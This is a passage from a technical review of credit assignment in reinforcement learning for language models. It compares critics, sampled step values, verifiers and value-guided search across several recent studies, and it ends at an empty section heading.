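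During its search, the Nemotron system accepts a proof only if it gets full marks on all 16 checks. *AdvancedMathBench* (2026) applies a similar rule with a separate 35-billion-parameter verifier, which must accept a proof in all eight checks. If the checks are independent and each catches a particular flaw 30% of the time, all eight miss it only 6% of the time. However, requiring more checks to pass also rejects more good proofs. If each check wrongly rejects a good proof 2% of the time, the proof passes all eight checks 85% of the time, but would pass 64 checks only 27% of the time.

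Repeating a check helps much less if every check misses the same flaw. The Nemotron verifiers and a separate jury of models each scored the system's 2026 IMO proofs at about 32 points in total, two above the official score. The entire gap came from two problems on which the official graders gave the proofs one point each. The gap is small, but because both sets of models overscored the same problems, Moshkov and colleagues suspect a shared blind spot rather than random error.

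### The designs compared

The gains in the last column come from different tests and baselines, so they do not rank the designs.

| Design | One model or two | What the verdict covers | Does the verdict shape the solver's training? | Gain at test time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RL^V | One | Answer | Only through shared weights | 4 points over the base method with an untrained judge, 512 samples |
| RISE | One, plus a critic | Answer | Only through shared weights | 0.2 points (3B) and 1.9 points (7B) over majority voting, 4 samples |
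| RL Tango | Two | Each step and the answer | Yes, in the advantage | Not tested |
| V1-PairRL | One | Pair of answers | Only through shared weights | 6.5 to 7.3 points over joint training on single scores, 16 samples |
| Learning to Self-Verify | One | Answer | Yes, as the only reward in one version; otherwise through shared weights | 0 to 3.4 points over majority voting, 32 samples (1.5B) |
| Self-Trained Verification | Two, from the same starting model | Answer, with an explanation | Yes, as text the solver reads | From 20.6% to 27.4% on hard mathematics, against an untrained verifier |
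| DeepSeekMath-V2 | Separate copies in training, one model at the end | Whole proof | Yes, as the reward | Five of six IMO 2025 problems; verifier's share not measured |
| Nemotron system | Three versions of one model | Whole proof | Yes, as the reward | 30 of 42 points at IMO 2026; verifier's share not measured |

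## Does credit within a response change the result of training?

Uniform credit is right on average, so the dispute between those who drop the critic and those who repair it is about how many samples a method needs to distinguish good steps from bad ones, and how many a trainer can practically generate.

### Luck before a token and luck after it

A value function can make a token's credit less noisy in two ways, and papers often treat them as one benefit.

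A critic can account for how the response was going before the token. In the failed algebra solution from earlier, the chance of success before the last step was 0.1. If the baseline is the value at the prompt, 0.5, the last step gets a credit of +0.5 or −0.5, and the average squared credit is 0.25. If the baseline is 0.1, the step gets +0.9 in one attempt out of ten and −0.1 in the others, and the average squared credit falls to 0.09. A critic provides this benefit even at λ = 1, where the credit is $R - V(h_t)$.

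A value function can also remove the effect of later luck from a token's credit. Suppose the first step of a solution is equally likely to raise the chance of success from 0.5 to 0.7 or lower it to 0.3. Its credit should be +0.2 or −0.2. At λ = 1 it is +0.5 or −0.5, because the final reward also depends on what happens in later steps. The variance of this credit is 0.25, and only 0.04 of that comes from the first step. Even a perfect critic doesn't remove the other 0.21 at λ = 1. At λ = 0 the credit is the change in value, which doesn't include later luck.

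*Li²SAO* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proves that the expected gradient is the same at every λ when the values are exact. A perfect critic with a low λ would therefore reduce the number of samples needed without changing the average direction of training, but an imperfect one also adds bias.

### Sampling the value of every step

Values can be estimated by sampling, which avoids the critic's bias. *VinePPO* (Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues, 2024) did this during training, relying on a language model's ability to resume from any point in a text. It divided each solution into steps, sampled continuations from the current policy at the start of each step (nine by default), and used their average reward as the value at that point.

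Every token in a step gets the same credit, which is the estimated value after the step minus the estimated value before it. The continuations are used only to estimate these values, not to train the policy. This is equivalent to setting λ = 0 at the level of steps, with value estimates that are noisy but unbiased.

In the algebra example, the sign error lowers the true value from 0.7 to 0.1. With nine continuations at each point, the error's credit would be −0.6 with a standard error of 0.18, so a single failed solution is enough to detect it. The good first step would get +0.2 with a standard error of 0.23, so detecting it takes several solutions.

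Kazemnejad and colleagues trained models with 1.1 and 7 billion parameters on MATH and the easier GSM8K. They compared VinePPO with PPO, GRPO, RLOO and two methods without reinforcement learning. Each method trained on 64 responses per problem. VinePPO had the highest test accuracy in all four combinations of model and dataset, and its lead was larger on MATH.

They also examined what was wrong with PPO's critic. Its predictions explained 70% to 90% of the variance in rewards, which is good by the usual measure. But when the critic had to pick the best of five possible next steps, it did little better than chance for most of training. The team judged its picks against true values estimated from 256 continuations per step. The critic's errors also grew as the response went on. The team suspects that early steps resemble the training data, so the critic can rely on memory there, while later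 steps are more varied. The result fits the value flattening that other researchers measured two years later, in that a critic can predict which responses will succeed without identifying which steps matter.

VinePPO's estimates were within 0.05 of the true value 70% to 90% of the time, while PPO's critic only gradually reached 65%. VinePPO's accuracy seems too high for an average of nine rewards. If the true value is 0.5, such an average can never be within 0.05 of it, because the nearest possible results are 4/9 and 5/9. Most partial solutions must therefore have been almost certain to succeed or to fail. Consistent with this, the team found that most steps barely changed the chance of success. That finding supports finer credit, because uniform credit rewards or penalizes every token equally even when only one or two steps decided the outcome.

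### What the extra samples cost

For a solution with ten equal steps, generating nine continuations from the start of each step produces about as much text as 50 full solutions. Training time increased much less than the amount of text, because modern software generates many continuations in parallel. A training step took up to twice as long as PPO's on the 7-billion-parameter model and up to five times as long on the smaller one.

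VinePPO made up for this by needing fewer training steps. With VinePPO, the larger model matched PPO's best accuracy in 2.8 times fewer steps and 1.51 times less time, and the smaller model did so in 9 times fewer steps and 3 times less time. VinePPO also does not need memory for a critic, which took 112 gigabytes for a 7-billion-parameter model. On the smaller model, sampling nine continuations per reasoning step gave better accuracy than sampling three or one, and reached a given accuracy sooner.

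This is good evidence that accurate step-level values beat a poor critic, but weaker evidence about the effect of credit itself. The team tuned PPO's λ by search, while VinePPO always uses the one-step change in value, so the two runs can differ both in how accurate the values are and in how much chance events later in the response affect a step's credit. The comparison with GRPO gives both methods the same number of training responses but doesn't count the continuations that VinePPO also generated. GRPO could have used those samples for much larger groups or more problems.

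The compute required also rises with the length of the solution. With 100 steps instead of ten, the continuations for one solution contain about as much text as 450 solutions. Using fewer, longer steps reduces this but makes the credit coarser.

### Weighting tokens by position

GRPO-λ, which Parthasarathi and colleagues proposed in 2025, is a much cheaper attempt at finer credit. It starts by rearranging GAE. Instead of adding up later changes in value for each token, one can take each change in value and pass it back to the tokens before it:

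$$\sum_t \hat A_t\, \nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid h_t) = \sum_t \delta_t \sum_{l=0}^{t-1} \lambda^l\, \nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_{t-l}\mid h_{t-l}).$$

Without a critic there is no $\delta_t$, so Parthasarathi and colleagues replace it with the group's advantage, which is the same for every token. They also tried a simpler version that multiplies each token's usual GRPO loss by a weight that grows with its position. Leaving out clipping, the two versions give these credits to a failed four-step answer with an advantage of −1 and λ = 0.5:

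| Step | GRPO | GRPO-λ, rearranged GAE | GRPO-λ, direct weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Sets up the right equation | −1 | −1.88 | −1 |
| 2. Restates it | −1 | −1.75 | −1.5 |
| 3. Drops a minus sign | −1 | −1.5 | −1.75 |
| 4. States the result | −1 | −1 | −1.88 |

Neither version can locate the sign error, because the weights depend only on position and would be the same if the error were in the first step.

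GRPO-λ still did better than GRPO. It raised the average on five mathematics benchmarks by more than 3 points, and by about 4.5 points on a 7-billion-parameter model, with no noticeable increase in training time. But Parthasarathi and colleagues report that every weighting they tried beat GRPO, including the two in the table, one of which emphasizes early steps and the other late ones. The gain therefore probably does not come from finding the steps that mattered, and I would not count GRPO-λ as evidence for finer credit. Both versions may instead help by enlarging the reward term relative to the penalty for drifting from the reference model.

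### Direction and noise

If a critic mainly reduces the number of samples needed, its advantage should shrink as batches grow. Wei and colleagues at Scale AI tested this in November 2026 with more than 1,200 training runs, 96 of them on language models. They describe each method by two numbers.

The alignment $c$ is the cosine of the angle between the method's average gradient and the true policy gradient, so it is 1 when the two point in the same direction. GRPO without the division by the standard deviation has an alignment of exactly 1. The division lowers it somewhat by giving some problems extra weight. Bootstrapping from a bad critic also lowers alignment.

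The noise scale $\nu$ is the variance of the gradient from one response, divided by the squared length of the average gradient. In a batch of $\nu$ responses, the noise in the gradient is as large as the signal.

These two numbers predict how well a batch of $B$ responses points in the right direction. If the average gradient is $\mu$, the batch gradient has an expected squared length of $\|\mu\|^2(1+\nu/B)$, where the second term is noise. The part that lies along the true gradient still averages $c\|\mu\|$. Dividing this by the typical length gives

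$$\text{expected cosine} \approx \frac{c}{\sqrt{1+\nu/B}}.$$

Larger batches reduce the noise but can't raise the cosine above $c$. A method with low noise and some bias can therefore do better than a noisier, less biased one at small batch sizes but worse at large ones.

Suppose that PPO has $c = 0.8$ and $\nu = 100$, and GRPO has $c = 0.95$ and $\nu = 400$:

| Batch size | PPO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|
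| 16 | 0.30 | 0.19 |
| 100 | 0.57 | 0.42 |
| 631 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| 4,096 | 0.79 | 0.91 |

Setting the two formulas equal and solving for $B$ gives the crossover:

$$B^* = \frac{0.8^2 \times 400 - 0.95^2 \times 100}{0.95^2 - 0.8^2} \approx 631.$$

If PPO uses its critic only as a baseline, its alignment is also close to 1. The formula then predicts that PPO does better at small batch sizes and that the gap gradually closes as batch size grows, without GRPO ever clearly outperforming PPO.

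Wei and colleagues checked the formula on two simulated control tasks, balancing a pendulum and making a two-legged robot called HalfCheetah run. The policies for these tasks are small enough that they could estimate the true gradient from about two million attempts. The formula's median error was 0.015 for the pendulum and 0.003 for HalfCheetah. On HalfCheetah, PPO always had lower alignment than GRPO, and it had less noise in 66 of 90 comparisons.

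As HalfCheetah episodes grew from 5 to 200 actions, GRPO's noise scale rose from 144 to 4,032. On the pendulum, GRPO overtook a heavily bootstrapped PPO at a batch size of 4 for episodes of 5 actions, 256 for 25 actions, and 65,536 for 200 actions. These results are the best support so far for the idea that uniform credit becomes a greater disadvantage as tasks get longer, though they come from small networks rather than language models.

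### Language models at different batch sizes

On mathematics, the team trained a 3-billion-parameter model three times at each setting. PPO used VAPO's length-adaptive λ with three values of the constant α. In the first token's credit, the final reward has a weight of almost zero at α = 0.1, 14% at 0.5 and 51% at 1.5. The table shows average accuracy on five benchmarks:

| Batch size | GRPO | PPO, α = 0.1 | PPO, α = 0.5 | PPO, α = 1.5 |
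|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 40.3% | 42.4% | 43.0% | 41.5% |
| 16 | 43.3% | 44.7% | 45.2% | 44.3% |
| 64 | 44.9% | 45.9% | 45.7% | 45.8% |
| 256 | 46.5% | 46.0% | 47.3% | 47.2% |
| 1,024 | 48.3% | 46.3% | 48.1% | 47.9% |
| 4,096 | 48.1% | 46.9% | 48.2% | 48.1% |

The best version of PPO leads GRPO by 2.7 points at a batch size of 4 and by 1.9 points at 16. By 1,024 it no longer leads, and the PPO version that relies most on its critic is 2 points behind GRPO.

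The terminal tasks were longer. A 4-billion-parameter model worked in a command line for up to 64 turns and 65,536 tokens, and hidden tests graded the result. PPO led at the two smaller batch sizes, by as much as 5.9 points, and the methods tied at the largest:

| Batch size | GRPO | PPO, α = 0.5 | PPO, α = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 29.1% | 33.8% | 32.0% |
| 512 | 32.9% | 37.5% | 38.8% |
| 2,048 | 38.9% | 39.1% | 38.5% |

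PPO needed much less compute than GRPO at small batches. With a batch of 128, it matched GRPO with a batch of 512 using an estimated 91 GPU-hours instead of 342. The 91 GPU-hours exclude about 50 spent pretraining a critic that all the terminal PPO runs shared, but even with all 50 added to a single run, PPO would have used less than half as much compute as GRPO. At a batch of 2,048, however, GRPO reached the same accuracy as PPO with 18% to 29% less compute.

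Each terminal setting had only one training run, so the published error bars show variation between repeated tests of the same model, not between training runs. The critics also had privileged information. This made little difference on mathematics, but on the terminal tasks the critic saw the grading tests and the target state, and the team did not test a critic without them.

The two methods also trained on different numbers of problems. GRPO made 16 attempts at each terminal task, while PPO made one. With a batch of 128, GRPO could therefore cover at most 1,600 of the 14,101 training tasks in 200 updates, while PPO had enough attempts to go through the whole set nearly twice. GRPO first had enough attempts to cover the set at a batch of 2,048, which is also where it caught up with PPO. On mathematics, GRPO first had enough attempts to cover all 10,000 problems at a batch of 256, and it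 caught up between 256 and 1,024.

This may be a coincidence. When the team measured gradients on mathematics, groups of 16 gave almost as good a direction as the best group size at every batch they tested. But they measured only single updates, not the effect of training on a small set of tasks for a whole run, so some of PPO's lead may come from more varied tasks rather than better credit assignment.

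Most of the critic's benefit seems to be available with little bootstrapping, which suggests that the benefit comes mainly from the better baseline or the greater variety of problems, rather than from removing later luck. On mathematics, the moderately bootstrapped PPO beat the lightly bootstrapped one by 1.5 points with a batch of 4 and by 0.9 with a batch of 16. Both gaps are less than twice their standard error, and they disappear at larger batches. On the terminal tasks, heavier bootstrapping was better with a batch of 128 and worse with a batch of 512. In the control tasks, PPO with λ = 1 scored within 0.004 of PPO with α = 1.5 at every batch size, on a scale from 0 to 1.

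### Agents that get one attempt

The case for a critic is strongest when a second attempt is slow or impossible. A coding agent may need an hour to finish a task, and a user who asks for help gives the agent only one conversation to learn from.

Hou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, address the problem of waiting for a whole group of attempts to finish. Many teams now train agents asynchronously, with the model generating attempts while the optimizer updates the weights. By the time the slowest attempt in a group finishes, the policy that produced the faster ones is out of date. The Tsinghua team's method, SAO, makes one attempt per task and trains on it as soon as it finishes.

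SAO has no group to supply a baseline, so it depends on its critic. It pretrains the critic on a large set of responses, updates it twice for each policy update, and freezes its attention layers, where training had been unstable. It also changes GAE to skip text that the agent did not write, such as the output of a command, and to compare the value at the end of one action with the value at the start of the next.

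The training used a model with 30 billion parameters, of which 3 billion are active at a time. Plain GRPO collapsed after about 160 steps. The fairer comparison is with a version of GRPO that uses SAO's rule for discarding tokens whose probabilities have changed too much:

| Benchmark | GRPO with SAO's rule | SAO |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025, with Python | 93.5% | 97.3% |
| BeyondAIME, with Python | 70.8% | 74.8% |
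| HMMT November 2025, with Python | 84.0% | 88.3% |
| IMOAnswerBench, with Python | 70.0% | 74.0% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software bugs) | 27.0% | 29.8% |

The two methods performed similarly at first but diverged after about 400 steps. Z.AI, a Chinese AI company, also used SAO to train GLM-5.2, an open model with 750 billion parameters. As in the Scale AI study, SAO covered more tasks per batch, with 128 compared with 16 for GRPO.

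To show that the critic matters, Hou and colleagues replaced it with the average of the last eight rewards for the same problem. Training with this baseline barely changed the model's scores, which went from 80.4% to 79.8% on AIME 2025 and from 53.3% to 55.3% on BeyondAIME. Because the model attempts each problem once per pass through the data, the eight rewards come from eight different passes, most of them by a weaker policy. The result shows that SAO needs a better baseline than this one, but not that it needs credit within a response.

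Another of their tests comes closer to answering this question. It compared credit for each token with credit for each turn, where all the tokens in a turn share one advantage. After 400 steps, token-level credit gave 89.8% on AIME 2025 and 66.8% on BeyondAIME. Turn-level credit gave 85.8% and 60.5% when each turn's value was the average of the critic's predictions for its tokens. The critic trained on every token in both versions, so the main difference was how finely the method divided the credit. A turn can contain thousands of tokens of reasoning, so it is much coarser than a step in VinePPO. The paper reports one result for each version, and a repeat would make this more convincing.

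### Starting without a trained critic

SAO's pretrained critic is not public, so Bai and colleagues at the Chinese retailer JD.com rebuilt the method without it. They compared their version, LiSAO, with GRPO on a 4-billion-parameter model in two settings. In the first, the model answered ordinary mathematics problems in a single response. In the second, it could run Python code over several turns.

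When policy updates began, LiSAO's critic predicted rewards less accurately in both settings than always guessing the average would have. After 100 steps, LiSAO trailed GRPO by 9.9 points on ordinary mathematics and by 6.0 points with Python. By step 500, it trailed by 1.7 points on ordinary mathematics and led by 1.4 points with Python. The team concluded that a critic is more useful over many turns, where it can score an early plan separately from a later mistake.

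Li²SAO, their October 2026 successor to SAO, avoids the bad start by beginning with groups of eight responses per problem. At first, the policy learns from group-relative advantages, as in GRPO, while the critic learns to predict how much better or worse each response did than its group's average. If the average weren't subtracted, the critic could do well just by recognizing easy problems. Once the critic ranks correct responses above incorrect ones often enough, training switches permanently to one response per problem and ordinary GAE.

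The table shows average accuracy on AIME 2024, 2025 and 2026 after 500 steps:

| Method | One response | Several turns with Python |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 63.6% | 61.8% |
| LiSAO | 61.9% | 63.2% |
| Li²SAO | 67.0% | 64.6% |

With a properly prepared critic, the contrast between the two kinds of task disappears. Li²SAO leads GRPO by 3.4 points with a single response and by 2.8 points with several turns. The three competitions have 90 problems in total, so LiSAO's lead of 1.4 points with Python amounts to about one problem. These results support preparing the critic well, but they don't show that the credit it assigns matters more over many turns. Switching to single responses also puts eight times as many problems in each batch.

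### A very large critic used as a baseline

In the largest of these experiments, Yang, Shi and colleagues at Tencent (*T1*, 2026) trained a 122-billion-parameter model to work in a command line, using a critic of the same size. Some tasks took more than 300 turns. The share of tasks the model solved on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 command-line tasks, rose from 49.4% to 64.0%.

Because λ is 1, each token's credit includes the effects of chance in everything that follows it, although the paper describes the critic as distributing credit across the turns. T1's reward is the number of tests passed divided by 20, instead of 1 or 0, so the credit can at least change sign within one attempt. Suppose an attempt passes seven tests, for a reward of 0.35, while the critic's prediction rises from 0.25 to 0.45 during the attempt. Early tokens then get +0.10 and late ones −0.10. The late tokens get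 negative credit because the reward was lower than the critic's prediction at that point, whether or not those tokens caused the shortfall.

Yang and colleagues also tried GRPO with the same tasks, reward and hardware. The GRPO model solved 51.7% of the test tasks at steps 10 and 20. The PPO model solved 56.2% at step 10 and between 55.1% and 57.3% from step 20 to step 60. The gap at step 20 was three to five tasks, and they report that repeated tests of one model vary by about three. PPO's larger gains came after step 60, but they did not test GRPO that late.

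In smaller trial runs, a higher learning rate made the critic much more accurate but did not improve the policy's reward. Similarly, in GenAC, also at λ = 1, a far more accurate critic added only about 1.5 points over an ordinary one. Once a baseline is reasonably good, further accuracy may not help much unless the method also uses the critic to remove the effect of chance in later tokens.

However, there may be good reason to avoid λ = 0 when training an agent with a critic. Suppose a coding agent introduces a bug on turn 3 and runs the tests on turn 40. An imperfect critic may miss the bug until it reads the test results. Its prediction then drops on turn 40, so at λ = 0 training penalizes the agent for running the tests. At λ = 1, turn 3 still receives negative credit, along with every other turn.

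### How to tell the two benefits apart

An experiment could separate them by using the same value estimates in three ways. VinePPO's sampled continuations would suit this, because they are unbiased and don't depend on how well a critic happens to train. Every run would use the same problems and the same starting model, and only the formula for the credit would change:

| Credit for a step | Luck before the step | Luck after the step |
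|---|---|---|
| Final reward minus the value at the prompt | Stays | Stays |
| Final reward minus the value before the step | Removed | Stays |
| Value after the step minus the value before it | Removed | Removed |

The difference between the first two rows would measure the benefit of a better baseline, and the difference between the last two would measure the benefit of credit within a response. Repeating the runs with a learned critic would show how much of each benefit remains despite the critic's errors.

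Further runs could test whether finer credit does anything beyond saving samples. All three formulas have the same average gradient, so researchers could measure each one's noise scale and set batch sizes in proportion. If the first formula is four times as noisy as the last, its batches would be four times as large. Equal results would mean that the choice between a critic and more sampling depends only on which takes less compute.

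Kazemnejad and colleagues found one sign that credit within a response might change the result of training. Among models with the same accuracy on the training problems, the one trained with VinePPO did better on new problems than those trained with uniform credit. One possible reason is that uniform credit reinforces everything in a successful answer, including steps that did nothing to solve the problem.

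## Can a judge of finished answers do the work of a value function?

Assigning credit to parts of a response requires an estimate of how likely the unfinished response is to succeed. Group-relative training provides no such estimate, but methods such as RL^V also train a verifier to judge finished answers. RL^V's results show that this verifier can rank those answers, which is part of the critic's third job. To provide a baseline, divide credit among steps or steer an answer while the model writes it, the verifier would have to score incomplete text, and whether that text is correct so far is a different question from whether it is likely to lead to a correct answer.

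### Correct so far or likely to succeed

In the Game of 24, a player combines four numbers by arithmetic to make 24. With 1, 1, 4 and 6, one solution is 4 × 6 × 1 × 1. The table shows three possible opening steps, with made-up values for a weak model that never revises its work and a stronger one that rechecks it:

| Opening step | Is it correct? | Value, weak model | Value, strong model |
|---|---|---|---|
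| 1 × 1 = 1 | Yes | 0.3 | 0.95 |
| 4 + 6 = 10 | Yes | 0 | 0.8 |
| 4 × 6 = 20 | No | 0 | 0.9 |

The weak model usually fails even after the correct step 1 × 1 = 1, while the strong model usually fixes the wrong step 4 × 6 = 20. The step 4 + 6 = 10 is arithmetically correct but leads to a dead end, because 1, 1 and 10 can make at most 20. A model that can't take that step back cannot solve the problem.

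The difference between a step's correctness and its value depends on the task. In *OVM, Outcome-supervised Value Models for Planning in Mathematical Reasoning*, Yu, Gao and Wang (2023) labeled steps once for whether they were correct and once for whether they were both correct and useful for reaching the right answer. The two labels agreed 98.6% of the time on the grade-school problems of GSM8K, but only 56.9% of the time in the Game of 24.

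They then used models trained on each kind of label to choose steps for a 7-billion-parameter solver. In the Game of 24, the model trained on correctness failed to steer the solver toward right answers. The model trained on usefulness succeeded, as did a value model trained only on whether whole solutions were right. On GSM8K, correctness worked as well as value. With 20 samples, 65.9% of the final candidates were right when correctness guided the solver and 65.8% when value did. Correctness is a good substitute for value when a problem has few dead ends, but proofs and long agent tasks probably have more of them than grade-school problems do.

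Yu and colleagues trained their value model on the same kind of labels as a verifier of finished answers, but applied them to every partial solution. RL^V could do the same by cutting its solutions at random points and training its verifier to predict whether each attempt will end in a correct answer. The labels already exist, so this would only require additional training prompts.

The resulting model would be a critic that shares weights with the solver. Skill at mathematics would not be enough to make it a good critic, as GPT-5's poor value estimates showed.

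### A verdict as a baseline

The verdict on a finished answer can't be the baseline for the tokens in that answer, because it depends on tokens that come later. Verdicts on the other answers in the group can be used in the baseline, but the trainer already has those answers' actual rewards.

The remaining option is to show the verifier each partial response and use its score as the baseline. At λ = 1 this doesn't change the average gradient, because the score depends only on the text so far, but it can add a lot of noise. Suppose a half-finished proof is correct, the verifier gives it 0.95, and the policy completes it one time in twenty. The average squared advantage is 0.0475 with the true value as baseline, 0.05 with no baseline, and 0.86 with the verifier's score, about 17 times as large as with no baseline.

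A trainer could recalibrate the scores, for example by replacing each one with the average reward of earlier responses that had a similar score at a similar length. That would prevent the worst errors, but it would give the same baseline to two partial answers that are both correct so far, even if one is much more likely to succeed.

### Steering before the answer is finished

A verifier of finished answers can't stop or redirect a bad attempt before it is complete. If a model writes 64 attempts of 16,384 tokens each, the verifier can act only after about a million tokens. A value function could score each attempt at 4,096 tokens. Dropping the worse half then would cut the total number of tokens generated by 37.5%, although a poor value function would also drop attempts that would have succeeded.

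Search methods usually use the saved tokens to branch out from promising attempts. Liu and colleagues, who urged PPO users to keep their critics, applied a tree search like AlphaGo's to text. Their program ran 50 simulations before choosing each token. Each simulation followed a promising branch, with a bonus for likely tokens that the search had seldom tried, and then used the critic's score of the new text to update the estimates along that branch. The program then chose the next token based on how often the search had visited each option.

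The task was to continue a negative text in a positive tone. Search raised the success rate from 52.4% to 86.7%, while using the same critic to choose among 50 finished texts gave 51.5%. But the continuations had at most 20 tokens, and by a simple estimate the search made generation about 100 times slower, which would be impractical for a long chain of reasoning.

Yu and colleagues reduced the cost by scoring whole steps instead of tokens. Their program sampled several next steps, kept the partial solutions with the highest predicted values, and continued from those. The table compares this search with ordinary sampling, where a scorer trained on the same kind of labels picked the best finished solution:

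| Task and solver | Samples | Choosing a finished solution | Search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24, Llama 2 7B | 20 | 65.3% | 78.7% |
| Game of 24, Llama 2 7B | 100 | 95.3% | 98.3% |
| GSM8K, Llama 2 7B | 20 | 65.5% | 69.0% |
| GSM8K, Llama 2 7B | 100 | 71.9% | 73.8% |
| GSM8K, Mistral 7B | 100 | 84.7% | 84.7% |

Search helped most when there were few samples. With 100 samples, ordinary sampling usually finds a right answer too, and the scorer only has to pick it out. The search figures are slightly inflated because Yu and colleagues reported results for whichever number of retained partial solutions worked best.

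These solutions were short and had clear steps. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Value-Guided Search for Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, extended the idea to reasoning of up to 16,384 tokens. They collected partial solutions from models of four sizes, cut them at random points, and let DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B finish them. They then trained a value model of the same size on the resulting 2.5 million continuations to predict whether each would end correct, wrong or unfinished. Training took 24 hours on 128 H100 GPUs.

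At test time, the solver writes two alternative blocks of 4,096 tokens for each partial solution. The program keeps the half of the blocks with higher predicted values and repeats until the solutions are complete. A weighted vote then decides among the finished answers. Blocks of this length worked better than shorter ones, which suggests that the value model was not reliable enough to use every few sentences.

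On four sets of competition problems, with a budget of 256 solutions, majority voting scored 39.7%, a weighted vote with the value model scored 43.2%, and search followed by a weighted vote scored 45.7%. (The abstract gives the search budget as 64, but the results table gives 256.) Using the value model to guide the search added 2.5 points over using it only to judge finished answers. Search also beat a control that picked blocks at random but kept the weighted vote, so the value model's choices during the search helped. Search brought no such benefit when the program picked the single highest-scored answer instead of voting.

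Wang and colleagues' estimate that scoring takes 0.024% as much compute as generation is too low, because it counts only one token each time the value model scores a block. The value model has to read the whole block, which takes about as much arithmetic as writing it when the value model is the same size as the generator, as RL^V's verifier is. Weighted voting requires the same reading, so the comparison with it still holds, but any saving in arithmetic over majority voting is only about half as large as it appears.

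The value model also guided larger solvers, though it had learned to predict only how often the 1.5-billion-parameter model succeeds. Search beat majority voting by 5.9 points with a 7-billion-parameter solver and by 1.4 points with a 14-billion-parameter one. On AIME 2025, however, the 14-billion-parameter solver scored 59.6% with search and 67.0% with majority voting. This could be because the value model sometimes discards work that the small model couldn't finish but the larger one could, although that benchmark has only 30 problems.

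### Testing judges of finished text on unfinished text

Wang and colleagues also trained a scorer only on complete responses, by showing it pairs and teaching it to prefer the correct one. They used it to guide the same search, which makes this a direct test of whether a judge of finished answers can steer unfinished ones. They also tried two process reward models trained by other teams:

| Scorer | What it learned from | Weighted vote only | Search and weighted vote |
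|---|---|---|---|
| Value model, 1.5B | Partial solutions and their outcomes | 43.2% | 45.7% |
| Preference model, 1.5B | Pairs of complete responses | 40.6% | 42.3% |
| Math-Shepherd, 7B | Sampled success rate after each step | 41.2% | 41.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM, 7B | Another model's verdict on each step | 39.8% | 40.2% |

The preference model, which judges complete responses, steered the search usefully. Search added 1.7 points with the preference model and 2.5 with the value model, a small difference relative to the noise. Most of the value model's lead was already present in the vote over finished answers. The value model may have been the better judge simply because it had far more data, with 2.5 million labeled continuations against 122,000 pairs. The preference model may have coped with partial text partly because a block of 4,096 tokens often contains a tentative answer.

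The process reward models gained almost nothing from search. Wang and colleagues suspect that long reasoning traces were too different from the text these models had trained on.

Liu and colleagues ran a similar test by replacing PPO's critic with the reward model in their tree search. On the tone task, success fell from 86.7% to 81.0%, still far above the 52.4% without search. Tone is an easy case, since a text that sounds positive halfway through will probably still sound positive at the end. On chatbot replies of up to 256 tokens, the average reward was 1.753 when the critic guided the search, 1.700 when the reward model did, and 1.718 without search. So searching with the reward model, which judges finished text, was no better than not searching, though the differences are small.

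A judge of finished answers can therefore steer some searches without being trained on partial text. However, these tests used a preference model and reward models, so RL^V's "Yes" or "No" verifier could behave differently on a partial answer.

### Why adding a verdict to the reward is riskier

When there is an answer key, a verifier's verdict on the whole answer adds no information about which step earned the reward. Some methods add the verifier's score to the reward anyway, or reward steps that the verifier accepts. Unlike subtracting a baseline, these changes to the reward can change which policy is best.

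Suppose a model can solve a kind of problem by a careful method that is right 60% of the time or by a slick one that is right 50%. The verifier accepts 60% of the careful answers and 90% of the slick ones. If the reward is correctness plus half the verifier's score, the careful method averages a reward of 0.60 + 0.30 = 0.90 and the slick one averages 0.50 + 0.45 = 0.95. Training therefore favors the worse method, and more data makes that result more certain. A baseline can't cause this because its average effect on the gradient is zero.

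There is a safe way to add scores for partial answers, called potential-based reward shaping. Let $\Phi(h_t)$ be any score for the text so far, set to zero once the response ends. Each token earns the change in this score as a bonus. Adding up the reward and all the bonuses from token $t$ onward gives

$$R + \sum_{k=t}^{T}\big[\Phi(h_{k+1}) - \Phi(h_k)\big] = R - \Phi(h_t),$$

because every intermediate score appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. What remains is the reward minus a baseline. The verifier can't mislead training in this form, but it also can't remove the effect of later luck from a token's credit.

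To separate steps within one response, the method has to credit each step only with its own change in score, as λ = 0 does. The gradient is then correct on average only if the scores are true values. In the Game of 24, a verifier that checks correctness would accept 4 + 6 = 10 as a valid step. If the weak model then writes 10 + 1 + 1 = 24, the verdict changes at that step, so the final step gets the whole penalty even though the first had already made 24 unreachable. RL Tango is exposed to this risk because it puts step verdicts directly into the advantage.

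### Opening up a programmed verifier

For many agent tasks, the verifier is a program that runs several checks. In WebShop, a simulated online store, the program checks whether the agent bought the right kind of product, with the right options, within the budget. *VICT* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses those checks to assign credit, whereas ordinary training keeps only the final score.

VICT records the result of each check and searches the log for actions linked to it. An action can be linked to a check because it changed the relevant fact, revealed it, made it final or broke a rule. VICT then recomputes the score with hypothetical changes to the check results, to find a small set of checks that mattered to the outcome. Actions linked to those checks get a bounded correction to their GRPO advantage. If the log does not show clearly which action was responsible, VICT leaves the advantage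 unchanged.

Suppose an agent has to heat an egg and put it on the countertop. It picks up the egg but puts it in the wrong place. GRPO penalizes every action equally, whereas VICT can give a positive correction to picking up the egg and a negative one to putting it in the wrong place.

The table shows success rates for a 7-billion-parameter model on WebShop and on ALFWorld, a set of text-based household tasks:

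| Credit rule | ALFWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 77.6% | 66.1% |
| Each check added as a reward | 88.6% | 78.2% |
| VICT with links between actions and checks shuffled | 79.4% | 67.3% |
| VICT | 93.7% | 83.6% |

Rewarding the checks alone gave about two-thirds of the improvement over GRPO. Tracing the checks to actions gave the rest, and the shuffled version shows that they have to be linked to the right actions. Writing the code to expose the checks took 6.5 to 11.5 hours per domain, and training on these two benchmarks took 12% to 17% longer.

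VICT's corrections reflect which checks an action affected, not how the action changed the policy's chance of success, so they are not estimates of value. Li and colleagues state that VICT lacks the guarantee that potential-based shaping provides, so it could in principle favor a different policy from the one the original reward favors. VICT also requires a verifier with separate, visible checks, which a language model that answers only "Yes" or "No" does not provide.

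### Using the judge to choose where to measure

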